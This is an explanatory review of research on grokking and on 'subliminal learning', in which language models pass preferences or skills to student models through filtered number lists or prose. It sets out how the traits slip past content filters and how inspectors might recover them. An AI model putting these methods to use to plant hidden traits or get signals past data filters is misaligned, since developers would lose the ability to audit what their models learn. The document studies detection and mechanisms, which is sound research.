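Prieto and colleagues also removed the delay by changing how the numbers were encoded. Networks usually get each number modulo 113 as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1, which makes memorizing easy. When each number was a random string of 14 bits instead, memorizing was harder, and accuracy on training and unseen sums rose together without regularization. The task was modular addition in both cases, so the delay depends partly on the encoding.

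This theory explains failures to grok better than it explains the success of the 2022 division run. With enough data, a network may generalize before the collapse stops it. Prieto and colleagues also suggest that slingshots, sudden spikes in the loss that optimizers such as Adam can cause, may prevent a full collapse in some networks. Either explanation could apply to the division run, which trained on half of all the equations.

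### From lazy learning to feature learning

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits the data using the features it started with (known as lazy training) and only later learns features that suit the task. This explanation doesn't depend on weight decay or rounding errors.

Large starting weights are one cause of lazy training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If both weights are 100, an input of 1 gives an output of 10,000, and raising each weight by 0.005 percent raises the output by about 1. If both weights are 1, raising the output by the same amount requires raising each weight by about 41 percent. A network with large weights can thus fit its training data while its features hardly change. This may be why Liu and colleagues could cause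 grokking by enlarging the starting weights.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the delay occurs only if the starting features fit the task poorly, the network starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalize eventually but not so much that the losses on training and unseen examples fall together. The data condition matches the narrow band of dataset sizes in which Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues saw long delays. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) supports the idea with a mathematical analysis of the early and late phases, including quantitative bounds.

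This theory and the one by Prieto and colleagues fit together fairly well. Kumar and colleagues explain why a network might start with a poor solution, but not why deeper networks often need weight decay to leave it. Prieto and colleagues argue that large weights and scores cause the collapse, which traps the network in its lazy solution unless weight decay prevents the collapse. Squared-error loss penalizes scores that are too large, so the network can't keep lowering the loss by scaling them up. That would explain why shallow networks with this loss can grok without regularization. Networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings, and the rounding problem does not obviously explain why.

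A delay can also arise without any change in features. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, the useful feature is present from the start, but its signal is weak, so the model learns to use it slowly.

### Where the usual explanation holds

"Weight decay and circuit formation" is a good short explanation of grokking in the modular-addition networks that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. In these networks, the circuit forms during the delay, weight decay removes the memorized solution, and a run without weight decay did not grok. The results on ungrokking and fixed weight norms make it likely that similar networks work the same way.

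Weight decay does not explain the delay in grokking in general. The 2022 division run had a delay without any weight decay, and in runs that do use it, a moderate increase shortens the delay. Weight decay is therefore better described as ending the delay than as causing it. The delay seems to occur because the network can quickly fit its training data in a way that does not generalize, after which the training loss does little to change it.

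Circuit formation is also too narrow an explanation of the delay. It describes what happens during the delay on modular addition, but linear models show similar delays and have no circuit to form. Both the weight norm and the circuit change during the delay, but no experiment described here shows that shrinking the weights causes the circuit to form.

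## Whether the data carry a hidden message

Number lists from a teacher model that prefers owls must differ somehow from a neutral teacher's lists, or training on them could not give a student model the same preference. The difference would be a hidden message if someone or something could read "owl" from the lists. Research since 2025 suggests that the lists contain a statistical bias, not a code. But a copy of the teacher's own model can turn that bias back into words with the right method.

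### The number-list experiment

In the number-list experiment, the teacher gets its love of an animal from a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation. The cat version in Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, states that the model loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should fill its answers with that love. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the user gives the numbers 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits. The teacher's answer begins 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.

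Blank and colleagues applied the usual numbers-only filter and also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, remove lists with any numerical allusion to cats. Its instructions mentioned 9 (for nine lives), 18 (for the hours a cat sleeps) and the sequence 99, 97, 116 (the standard computer codes for the letters c, a and t). They trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

Researchers measure the result by asking the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." In Blank and colleagues' replication with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, students named the cat in 67.7 percent of answers on average, compared with 2.0 percent before training. The six runs varied a lot, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 49 to 86 percent. Direct questions can miss part of the effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students give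 "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still bring up the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, count a preference as transferred only if it is stronger in the student than in both the untrained model and a control student trained on neutral numbers, because training on any numbers at all might shift a model's animal preferences. They found meaningful transfer from instructed teachers in only one of the four models they tried, again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

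### What would count as a message

In Vicary's story about the cinema, the message was a short text that anyone could have read if the film had stopped at the right frame. A coded letter is harder to read, but its writer and reader still share a rule that connects the signs to their meaning. A footprint, by contrast, carries information about a shoe without anyone having written it, and someone who has the shoe can confirm the match.

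The number lists would be a message in the full sense only if there were a rule by which certain numbers stand for owls. They could instead be more like a footprint, which would only require the owl instruction to make some numbers slightly more likely.

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, reject the idea that the models encrypt and decrypt a message. They explain the transfer as the sum of many weak correlations. For a request p, an answer r and an animal instruction s, they compare how likely the answer is with and without the instruction:

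log P(r | p, s) − log P(r | p)

The teacher generates its answers with the instruction, so this difference is positive on average, even if the answers have nothing to do with owls. Training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's answers. One way this can happen is that the student starts behaving as if it had the instruction too.

In the earlier example of an owl teacher that writes slightly too many 7s, each digit raises the odds that this teacher is the author by a factor of 1.0005 on average. Over 10,000 digits, the factor compounds to about 220.

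The tilt in real lists is larger. Language models read and write text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or a few digits. Blank and colleagues' measurements imply that the tokens in a cat-loving teacher's lists are typically about 15 percent more likely with the cat instruction than with no system prompt. Some of this increase may come from the instruction's enthusiastic wording rather than its mention of cats.

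Syla and Li assume that instructions affect a model's log probabilities roughly linearly, so the contributions of separate examples add up. Their argument explains why a small tilt can matter, but not what the tilt consists of. Researchers have proposed several answers to that question.

### Numbers tied to animals

Token entanglement is the proposal closest to a code. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) suggested in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that a model's training accidentally ties certain numbers to certain animals, such as "087" to "owl".

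A model chooses its next token by comparing its internal state with a fixed output vector for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the higher the token's score. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but the vectors have only a few thousand dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Some unrelated tokens have vectors that point partly in the same direction.

Suppose the vector for "owl" is (1, 0) and the vector for "087" is (0.3, 0.95). An instruction that moves the state 2 units towards "owl" raises the score of "owl" by 2 and the score of "087" by 0.6, so the teacher writes 087 a little more often. When a student learns to do the same, its state moves towards "087", and each unit of this movement raises the score of "owl" by 0.3.

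Zur and colleagues induced some preferences without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved the number 23, its preference for cats rose from 1 to 90 percent. This kind of prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas training on number lists had worked for 7 of 18 in the 2025 paper. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the others. In many cases, Zur and colleagues could identify the animal just by counting numbers.

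Entanglement explains only part of the transfer. Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so Zur and colleagues prevented an owl-loving teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability under 5 percent. The success rate fell from 60 to about 28 percent. If entanglement explained all of the transfer, the lists would come close to containing a message, since an inspector could look up the animal in a table of numbers.

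*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against entanglement. Blank and colleagues report that students in that study acquired the preference even when they trained only on tokens not entangled with the animal. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement does not explain how selectively students use the word. A student that prefers cats never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, though it should if training had just made the word more likely everywhere.

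*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reaches a middle position, that entanglement causes some of the transfer through number lists but is not the main cause. Part of the disagreement may also be about what counts as a link between a number and an animal. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four meanings:

- The model's probabilities for the two rise and fall together.
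- Their output vectors point in similar directions.
- Researchers can read the animal off the model's temporary internal state.
- That state controls the answer.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, the result with the number 23 does not by itself show that 23 carries the preference for cats when a student model trains on number lists.

### Points where teachers would differ

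Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare points in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. Morgulis and Hewitt explain that the preceding text usually leaves few plausible continuations. But at a few points, several are about equally plausible, and the animal instruction can determine which one the teacher writes.

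Suppose 5 and 6 are almost equally likely as the next digit, but a cat-loving teacher is more likely to write 5 and an owl-loving teacher 6. After a different request, this might be reversed. A 5 alone would then not identify the animal, so a table of numbers and animals would not help an inspector. Recognizing a divergence token requires knowing what the model would have written with a different instruction, and the obvious way to find out is to run the model.

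Tests with shuffled numbers support the view that context matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) describe two in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In one, Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, which kept the full set of numbers but destroyed their order and their connection to the requests. Transfer fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano. Schrodi and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen and Gemma models.

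Divergence tokens are one answer to where the influence lies in the lists, but they don't explain why a student that learns to write 5 instead of 6 at certain points should start to show a preference for cats.

### A direction in place of a word

Blank and colleagues' explanation does not depend on any particular number. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of values, called activations. A steering vector is a direction that, when added to these activations, shifts the model's behaviour towards a trait. They argue that the cat instruction affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training on the teacher's numbers builds a similar vector into the student.

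The researchers found the teacher's vector by giving the original model the same number requests with the cat instruction and with a neutral one, then averaging the difference in activations. They found the student's vector by comparing the trained student with the original model, both with the neutral instruction. The two vectors became closely aligned as training went on. For a control student trained on neutral numbers, alignment with the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

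The alignment could have been a side effect of learning the preference, so Blank and colleagues removed each vector to see what would happen.

- On the teacher's side, they removed the vector from the activations while the teacher wrote its numbers, and left the cat instruction in place. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost no preference for cats.
- On the student's side, they took a student that already had the preference and reset its activations along its vector to the original model's values. This removed more than half of the preference.

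Adding the vectors had the opposite effect. A teacher with the vector but no cat instruction wrote numbers that transmitted the preference, and adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it favour cats. But adding the vector to Qwen did not produce as strong a preference as training did, so Blank and colleagues describe it as the main mechanism, not the only one.

They also used steering to predict which preferences would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they measured how often the steered original model named the animal and how often a trained student did. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75. Steering never worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Steering did work for peacocks, and that preference transferred after ten passes through the training data, though not after two.

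Tang and colleagues qualify this prediction. They compared 102 teachers trained under different settings, all of which preferred dogs. Teachers with more effective steering vectors also tended to transmit the preference better, but this link disappeared once Tang and colleagues accounted for how strongly each teacher preferred dogs. Steering may therefore help predict which animal preferences transfer but add little to predicting which dog-preferring teacher will transmit best.

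In the most important result on whether there is a message, Blank and colleagues steered some teachers in random directions, and students trained on those teachers' numbers learned the same directions. A random direction has no content to express, so the process that copies a direction from teacher to student does not depend on meaning. A student comes to prefer cats because the direction it learns happens to be connected with cats in its own activations.

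This also explains how a preference can survive the filter. Adding a vector changes everything a model writes. A filter can remove the changes that have to do with cats, but arbitrary quirks of the model, such as a slightly different choice of digits, remain in the lists.

Every conversation with a chat model contains the same formatting markers, whether it is about numbers or animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that a preference the student learned from numbers can affect its answers about animals through these shared markers. Applying the trained changes only at the shared tokens reproduced the effect, and applying them only at the other tokens removed it.

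### Random numbers with the right frequencies

Tang and colleagues tested a simpler possibility, that a student needs only to learn how often the teacher produces each number. They used small models that had not learned to follow instructions, so they fine-tuned each teacher to have a favourite animal.

1. They collected the first number from each of 10,000 answers by the teacher and counted how often each number occurred.
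2. They took lists by the untrained model and replaced every number with a random draw that followed the teacher's frequencies.
3. They trained a student on the resulting lists.

No number in these lists depends on the request or on the numbers around it. The table shows the average probability that a student gave to the target animal when completing sentences such as "My top pick for favorite animal is the". All figures are for Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights.

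| Animal | Teacher's own lists | Random numbers with the teacher's frequencies | Control | Transfer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 73.0% | 45.9% | 1.1% | 62% |
| Cat | 44.6% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 48% |
| Lion | 57.7% | 30.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| Pig | 32.9% | 22.9% | 0.5% | 69% |

With the random numbers, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained across these four animals and three variants of the model. In four larger models from another family, OLMo, only 5 to 36 percent of the transfer of an elephant preference remained.

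Transfer depends on which numbers are frequent. Tang and colleagues reassigned the frequencies at random among numbers with the same number of digits, so that the lists were just as uneven but favoured different numbers. In five of six comparisons, transfer fell to near the control level.

The percentages for Pythia probably overstate how much of the original signal lies in the frequencies. The teachers in these tests had learned to stop early and wrote barely more than one number per answer, while the random lists had about ten. With one random number per answer, only 29 percent of the transfer for dogs remained in the finished Pythia-160M model. Transfer in Pythia also depends on context, since it roughly halved when Tang and colleagues deleted the example numbers from the requests the student saw.

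Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the earlier shuffling tests, in which transfer mostly disappeared even though every number remained. Those tests used larger models that followed instructions, so how much frequencies matter may depend on the model.

In the Pythia models, the lists are partly like a record of throws of a loaded die. Someone could detect the bias by counting, but a surplus of 4s doesn't refer to dogs. To link the bias to a preference for dogs, an inspector would need something to compare the lists with, such as lists from teachers with known preferences.

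The data do not have to come from a teacher with the trait. In logit-linear selection, researchers start from an existing collection of paired answers, one of which is marked as better. They score each pair by how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" strengthens a model's preference for the answer marked as better, then train a student on the pairs with the highest scores. According to Syla and Li, the researchers also filter out examples directly related to the trait. The texts existed before anyone chose a trait, so their writers cannot have hidden it in them, and all the influence comes from which pairs are selected.

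### Filtered text that keeps its hints

In phantom transfer, a variant of subliminal learning, the data turned out to contain something much closer to a readable hint. Draganov and colleagues introduced it in 2026, and Feng and colleagues restate the design. The teacher model has a preference for a target such as the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan, and it answers ordinary written requests instead of continuing number lists. Rules remove answers that refer to the target, and a language model given the target then removes answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still develop the preference.

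According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers keep subtle traces of the preference. People and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. For instance, answers about breakfast might recommend tea unusually often. So although the effect survived a filter designed to detect the preference, it may not be better evidence for a well-hidden signal than the number lists are.

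Such hints would also help explain why phantom transfer can work between different models. Any model trained on English text associates a fondness for tea with Britain, whereas an odd preference for certain digits may have meaning only within the model that has it.

Phantom transfer is a reason not to conclude that data contain no readable clue just because a filter found none. The number lists could also contain clues that Claude Haiku 4.5 missed, though lists of digits leave far less room for hints than prose does. In Tang and colleagues' lists, the numbers were in random order, so a sequence such as 99, 97, 116 could occur only by chance, yet much of the preference still transferred in Pythia.

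### A skill that no sentence conveys

A preference for owls is easy to imagine as a message because it fits into a short sentence, but a skill does not fit into one. Telling people that they are good at counting letters does not make them better at it.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student model can learn from a teacher to count how often a given letter occurs in a string of 11 to 13 words. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised its accuracy on this task from 27.3 to 97.6 percent. The teacher then answered ordinary requests unrelated to letter counting. Dubiński and colleagues removed requests and answers with words related to letter counting or spelling, and trained a student on 11,000 of the remaining answers.

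The student's accuracy rose to 44.1 percent. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests reached 26.6 percent, so the improvement did not come from the requests or the extra training. In another version, Dubiński and colleagues trained both teacher and student only in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the student reached 59.8 percent.

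None of the system prompts tried made the original model count as well as the student did. The best steering vector found raised the original model's accuracy to 48.8 percent. With that vector, the model still failed every test with more occurrences of the letter than the training examples had contained, whereas the stronger student got 11.1 percent of those right. A single steering vector may therefore explain simple preferences well but skills only incompletely.

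The data in this experiment were prose, so the warning from phantom transfer applies. Still, it is hard to think of a hint in an answer about another subject that would help a reader count letters. A more serious reservation is that the original model could already count letters to some extent, and training may have brought out that ability.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that the original model lacked, predicting the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. A student trained on the teacher's text learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the correct answers. A second student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the text. Its predictions explained 38 percent of the variation, compared with 92 percent for the teacher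 and 27 percent for a simple linear formula. In these two experiments, training on text alone strengthened an existing skill but did not teach a new one.

### Hidden from whom

The best evidence that the number lists are readable comes from *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), in which Hu, Koyejo and Potts looked for the system prompt that makes a given set of lists most likely.

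With unlimited, unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt would in principle fit the lists best, and under mild conditions no other prompt would fit equally well. For any candidate prompt, the average loss on the lists has two parts. One comes from the randomness in the teacher's choices and is the same for every candidate. The other measures how far the model's probabilities with the candidate prompt are from the teacher's, and it is zero only if they match exactly.

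Nobody can try every possible sentence, so Hu and colleagues developed an indirect method called SALVE.

1. They put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally be. They trained these vectors, and not the model, to make the number lists as likely as possible.
2. They asked the model to state its system prompt in words.
3. They built up the answer sentence by sentence and kept the versions that made the lists most likely.

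The method recovered 20 prompts from lists written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of them named the right animal. One prompt recovered from the cat lists describes an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's real one.

Showing the lists to a language model worked much worse. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the lists and had it propose prompts, with feedback on how well each one fitted. It did not name the animal in any of 20 runs, and one of its proposals described a "strict numeric puzzle solver". Several other automated searches also failed every time, even though they used Qwen itself, and they often produced gibberish that fitted the lists fairly well.

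SALVE also recovered the animal from lists that hardly changed the students trained on them, including lists by two Llama models. Data can therefore contain information about the teacher's preference without having much effect on a student. An inspector who recovers "cats" from a dataset learns something about its source, but cannot conclude that a model trained on it will love cats.

An inspector could not rely fully on this method. Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets that researchers had built to transmit a trait. The recovered prompts can also contain invented details. One recovered from data selected to encourage flattery includes a remark about being judgmental about carbs. An inspector who did not already know the trait would have to decide which parts of a prompt to believe.

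The signal in the number lists is hidden from people who read them and from filters that look for allusions to the animal. An inspector who counts the numbers and can compare them with lists from other teachers can detect it more easily, but only for some animals and models. It is easiest to detect for someone who has the teacher's base model and a method like SALVE. A developer who trains a student from the same base model would be in that position.

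It is fair to say that the number lists carry a "hidden signal", but "hidden message" is misleading because nobody encoded anything in them. Their connection with owls comes mostly from how one particular model responds to owls and to numbers.

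## Whether trait transfer needs a shared starting point

Trait transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student start from the same base model, but it can also occur between models with different starting weights and even different designs. Some researchers had thought a shared start was necessary, partly because of a theorem that Cloud and colleagues proved in 2025. The theorem explains why a shared start helps but does not cover models without one.

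### The 2025 theorem

The theorem, as Brockers and colleagues restate it, concerns a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. The teacher's weights change when it acquires a trait, and the student then takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any inputs. The inner product of the student's step and the teacher's change is never negative.

The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive if two changes point in broadly the same direction, zero if they are perpendicular and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Under the theorem, the student's first step therefore never leads away from the teacher and nearly always leads at least slightly towards it.

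The proof is short if the loss is half the squared error and the teacher's change is small. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix of the outputs' sensitivities to the weights, with one row per output and one column per weight.

1. The teacher's outputs change by approximately Jd.
2. The student still gives the old outputs, so its error is Jd. With a learning rate of α, its gradient step is αJᵀJd. Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped, and it converts errors in the outputs into changes in the weights.
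3. The inner product of this step with d is α‖Jd‖², where ‖Jd‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the outputs. A sum of squares cannot be negative.

If a network has two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), d = (0.3, 0.1) and α = 0.1, the teacher's output rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The student's step is 0.1 × 0.5 × (1, 2) = (0.05, 0.1), and its inner product with d is 0.015 + 0.01 = 0.025.

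Suppose a second output measures the trait and equals three times the first weight plus the second. The teacher's change d came from one gradient step that raised this output by 1.0. The student trained only on the first output, but its step also raises the second, by 0.25. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses this kind of case, in which the teacher also takes a single step, and likewise finds that the student cannot move away from the teacher's goal.

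However, the student does not copy every change in the teacher. A third output, equal to the first weight minus the second, would rise by 0.2 in the teacher and fall by 0.05 in the student. The guarantee covers only what the teacher was trained to improve, not the side effects of that training.

### Why different starts break the guarantee

The proof uses the shared starting point twice. The student begins with the outputs the teacher had before training, so its error is only what that training changed. Both models also have the same J, so the product is a square.

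Suppose the student's sensitivities are (1, −4) instead of (1, 2), but its output starts at the same value. Its error is still 0.5, so its step is (0.05, −0.2). The inner product with the teacher's change is 0.015 − 0.02 = −0.005, so the student moves slightly away from the teacher. In general, this product is α times the inner product of J₁d and J₂d, where J₁ and J₂ belong to the two models. It can be positive or negative.

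Independently trained models would rarely start with the same outputs either. If the student's output starts 2 below the teacher's old one, its error is 2.5, and only 0.5 of that comes from the trait. Comparing the weights also makes less sense, because the first weight in one model may play the same role as the fortieth in another. If the models differ in size, the inner product is undefined.

In early experiments, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Tang and colleagues write that these failures, together with the theorem, suggested that a shared initialization might be necessary for transfer.

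*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the same view with a different argument. It treats the teacher, while it generates data, as essentially a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in the numbers. Only a student with the same random structure could map that shift back to the same preference. The argument is persuasive if the link between numbers and animals is completely arbitrary. But models trained on similar human text might learn some of the same links, in which case the argument would show only that transfer between them should be weaker.

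### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a step in the right direction, but it does not guarantee that the step is large enough to matter, even for models with a shared start. If the teacher's change in the example were (0.2, −0.1), the teacher's output would change by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the student would learn nothing.

The theorem also covers only the first training step, whereas real students take hundreds or thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local statement that holds near the shared start. A teacher that has moved further from that start is easier to tell apart from the original model, so the student gets a clearer signal at first. But over many steps, the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

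Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the alignment throughout training. They used Cloud and colleagues' experiment, in which a small network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. A student with the same starting weights then learned to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise.

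Although the students had never trained on a digit, they got an average of 55 percent of the test digits right over 100 runs, compared with 10 percent by chance. Single runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent.

At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for recognizing digits. The inner product was positive on 78 percent of steps, but the alignment was very weak, with an average angle of about 89.6 degrees. To test whether this weak alignment mattered, they removed from each step the part that pointed towards better digit recognition. Students matched the meaningless outputs just as well, but their accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent.

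This is good evidence that the theorem's explanation holds for a full training run, at least in a small network. Every student in the experiment shared its teacher's starting weights, so the experiment did not test whether a shared start is necessary.

### Replacing parts of a digit classifier

Brockers and colleagues directly tested whether trait transfer needs a shared starting point, using a similar network. Its two hidden layers turn an image into 256 numbers, which feed into two separate sets of output weights, called heads. The class head turns the numbers into scores for the ten digits, and the auxiliary head turns them into meaningless outputs, ten by default. The teacher's training leaves its auxiliary head unchanged. The student trains only on the meaningless outputs, so its class head doesn't change.

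They gave the student new random weights in one part of the network at a time and repeated each test 20 times.

| Part with new random weights | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| None | Approaches the teacher's as the number of auxiliary outputs grows |
| One or both hidden layers | Lower, but well above chance with enough auxiliary outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Much lower |
| Class head | At chance, with any number of auxiliary outputs |

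A new class head eliminates transfer because the student never learns which score belongs to which digit. Even if its hidden layers separated the ten digits perfectly, a random class head would assign the labels arbitrarily and might label every 3 as a 7. On average, one digit in ten gets the correct label by chance, so mean accuracy is 10 percent, although an individual student can exceed 20 percent.

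New hidden layers do less damage because the shared auxiliary head gives the student a fixed target. With 50 auxiliary outputs, the student has to reproduce 50 combinations of the teacher's 256 internal numbers. If it does this on noise and the match carries over to real digits, its internal numbers agree with the teacher's on those 50 combinations, however it computes them. The shared class head can then extract some information about the digit from them. By Brockers and colleagues' estimate, the share of the teacher's signal that survives is about the number of auxiliary outputs divided by 256, or 4 percent for 10 outputs and 20 percent for 50.

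Transfer persisted when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when it was a convolutional network, a different type often used for images. But the student had to be about as flexible as the teacher. Students with a very narrow first layer could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and those with a very wide one mostly overfitted the noise.

Brockers and colleagues conclude that "a closely matched initialization is not necessary". Their results support this well for the hidden layers, which hold about 98 percent of this network's weights. But the initialization also includes the two heads, and they report that transfer requires a class head close to the teacher's. Given such a class head, either similar starting weights in the hidden layers or a similar auxiliary head is enough for better-than-chance accuracy, but good accuracy requires both. This experiment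 therefore shows that a student can do without most of the shared weights, but not all of them.

A fully shared start was not always enough either. When Brockers and colleagues greatly increased the number of internal values in both networks, the student's accuracy first improved and then collapsed, while the teacher's stayed high. This happened mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted away from the teacher's during training. Keeping that head fixed slowed the decline considerably.

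A language model scores every token with one output layer, so it has no separate heads for numbers and animals. Brockers and colleagues suggest that transfer between language models may depend on how similar their output layers are, but they did not test this.

### Two meanings of a shared start

Two language models might start from the same random weights before pre-training, or from the same base model. The theorem applies to a shared base model, since the teacher and student then have identical weights when the teacher's fine-tuning begins.

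In Tang and colleagues' experiments, "initialization" means the random weights before pre-training. Two models can start from the same random weights and still become different base models. If they see the same texts in a different order during pre-training, they end up with different weights, and the theorem no longer covers transfer between them.

The main experiments used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also used OLMo models with about a billion weights, which differ in their random starting weights, their training dataset, or both. The control students trained on number lists from the teacher's base model, which did not have the preference.

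### Counting students that beat every control

Transfer between different models is often too weak to show up in an average, so Tang and colleagues counted what they call exceedances. For each animal and pairing of base models, a student trained on a biased teacher's lists counts as an exceedance if it gives the animal a higher probability than any control student does.

Some students beat every control by luck. In a typical pairing, 10 teachers and 30 training recipes produced 300 students, and each recipe also had one control. If the lists had no effect and the recipes were equally good, about 10 of the 300 students would still beat all 30 controls. To estimate this number more exactly, Tang and colleagues randomly reassigned the control label among the runs with the same recipe and recounted the students that beat every control. They repeated this 20,000 times.

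The table shows the share of runs that were exceedances and how many percentage points of probability these students were above their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Exceedances | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
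| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred under all of these conditions. When both the random weights and the data order differed, students beat their best control in 5,010 of 26,879 runs. In 95 percent of the random reassignments, the count was 586 or lower. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation, even though about four in five students did not beat their best control.

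The medians include only students that passed the test, so 0.8 points is the typical gain among that 19 percent, not among all students. The gap between 35.3 and 0.8 also partly reflects the mix of animals, because dogs transferred best and made up a larger share of the same-model runs. For dogs alone, the medians are 49.0 and 5.6 points, so the difference is still large, but about ninefold instead of 44-fold.

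Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. The controls got worse by a similar amount without acquiring the preference, so the damage does not explain the transfer. But students in practical use would probably not be trained this way, and their gains might be smaller. The OLMo students also showed transfer between different models, and their language ability barely declined.

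### Which shared property matters

In Pythia models, sharing the random starting weights increased transfer even when the data order differed. For dogs, average transfer across all runs was about 7 points higher than between models that shared neither. Sharing only the data order did not increase average transfer.

In the OLMo results, by contrast, students from the same base model as their teacher exceeded the threshold in 86 percent of runs, with a median gain of 9.6 points. Students that started from the same random weights as their teacher but had different training texts exceeded it in 37 percent of runs, with a median gain of 2.1 points. When the random weights differed too, the figures were 37 percent and 2.5 points, so sharing the random weights made no detectable difference.

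In both families, transfer is strongest between models with the same base model. This fits the theorem, which applies only to that case. Sharing random weights before pre-training helps less generally, probably depending on how much of the original similarity remains after pre-training.

Transfer can also work when the teacher and student come from different checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different times during pre-training. Tang and colleagues made teachers from each of 13 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, then trained students from the same 13 checkpoints on the teachers' lists. The checkpoint at step 85,000 produced fairly good teachers but poor students, and its teachers transmitted their preference better to students from later checkpoints than to students from their own.

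Across these combinations, and in similar tests with other Pythia models, the researchers could predict transfer well by multiplying a teacher score by a student score and correcting for how close the checkpoints were. Transfer between two different models may therefore fail because one is a poor teacher or a poor student in general, rather than because their starting points are incompatible.

### Seeds that were not different

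To isolate the effect of random starting weights, researchers need models that differ in nothing else. The PolyPythia collection seemed to include such models in its "weight-seed" versions of Pythia-160M, which supposedly had different starting weights from the original but the same data order.

Tang and colleagues found that the released weight-seed models do not fit this description. Their weights differ from the original's at step 0 but match exactly at step 1, apparently because something reset them. To check that the finished models descend from the step-1 weights, Tang and colleagues looked at parts of the weights that never receive a signal from the data. Those parts had only shrunk from their step-1 values, as expected from weight decay.

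Because of the reset, the released weight-seed models began with the same weights as the original Pythia-160M. Transfer from the original to one of these models in any earlier comparison is therefore not evidence of transfer between different initializations. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with different random starting weights and used them for the third row of the table. The fourth row uses the "full-seed" PolyPythia models, which they confirmed do have different random starting weights. The digit experiments used newly trained networks rather than PolyPythia models.

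The faulty models had the same random weights and data order as the original, but transfer between them and the original was much weaker than within a single model. The optimizer, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, still contained a record of a gradient from before the reset. By the end of pre-training, the faulty models were about as far from the original as models with a different data order.

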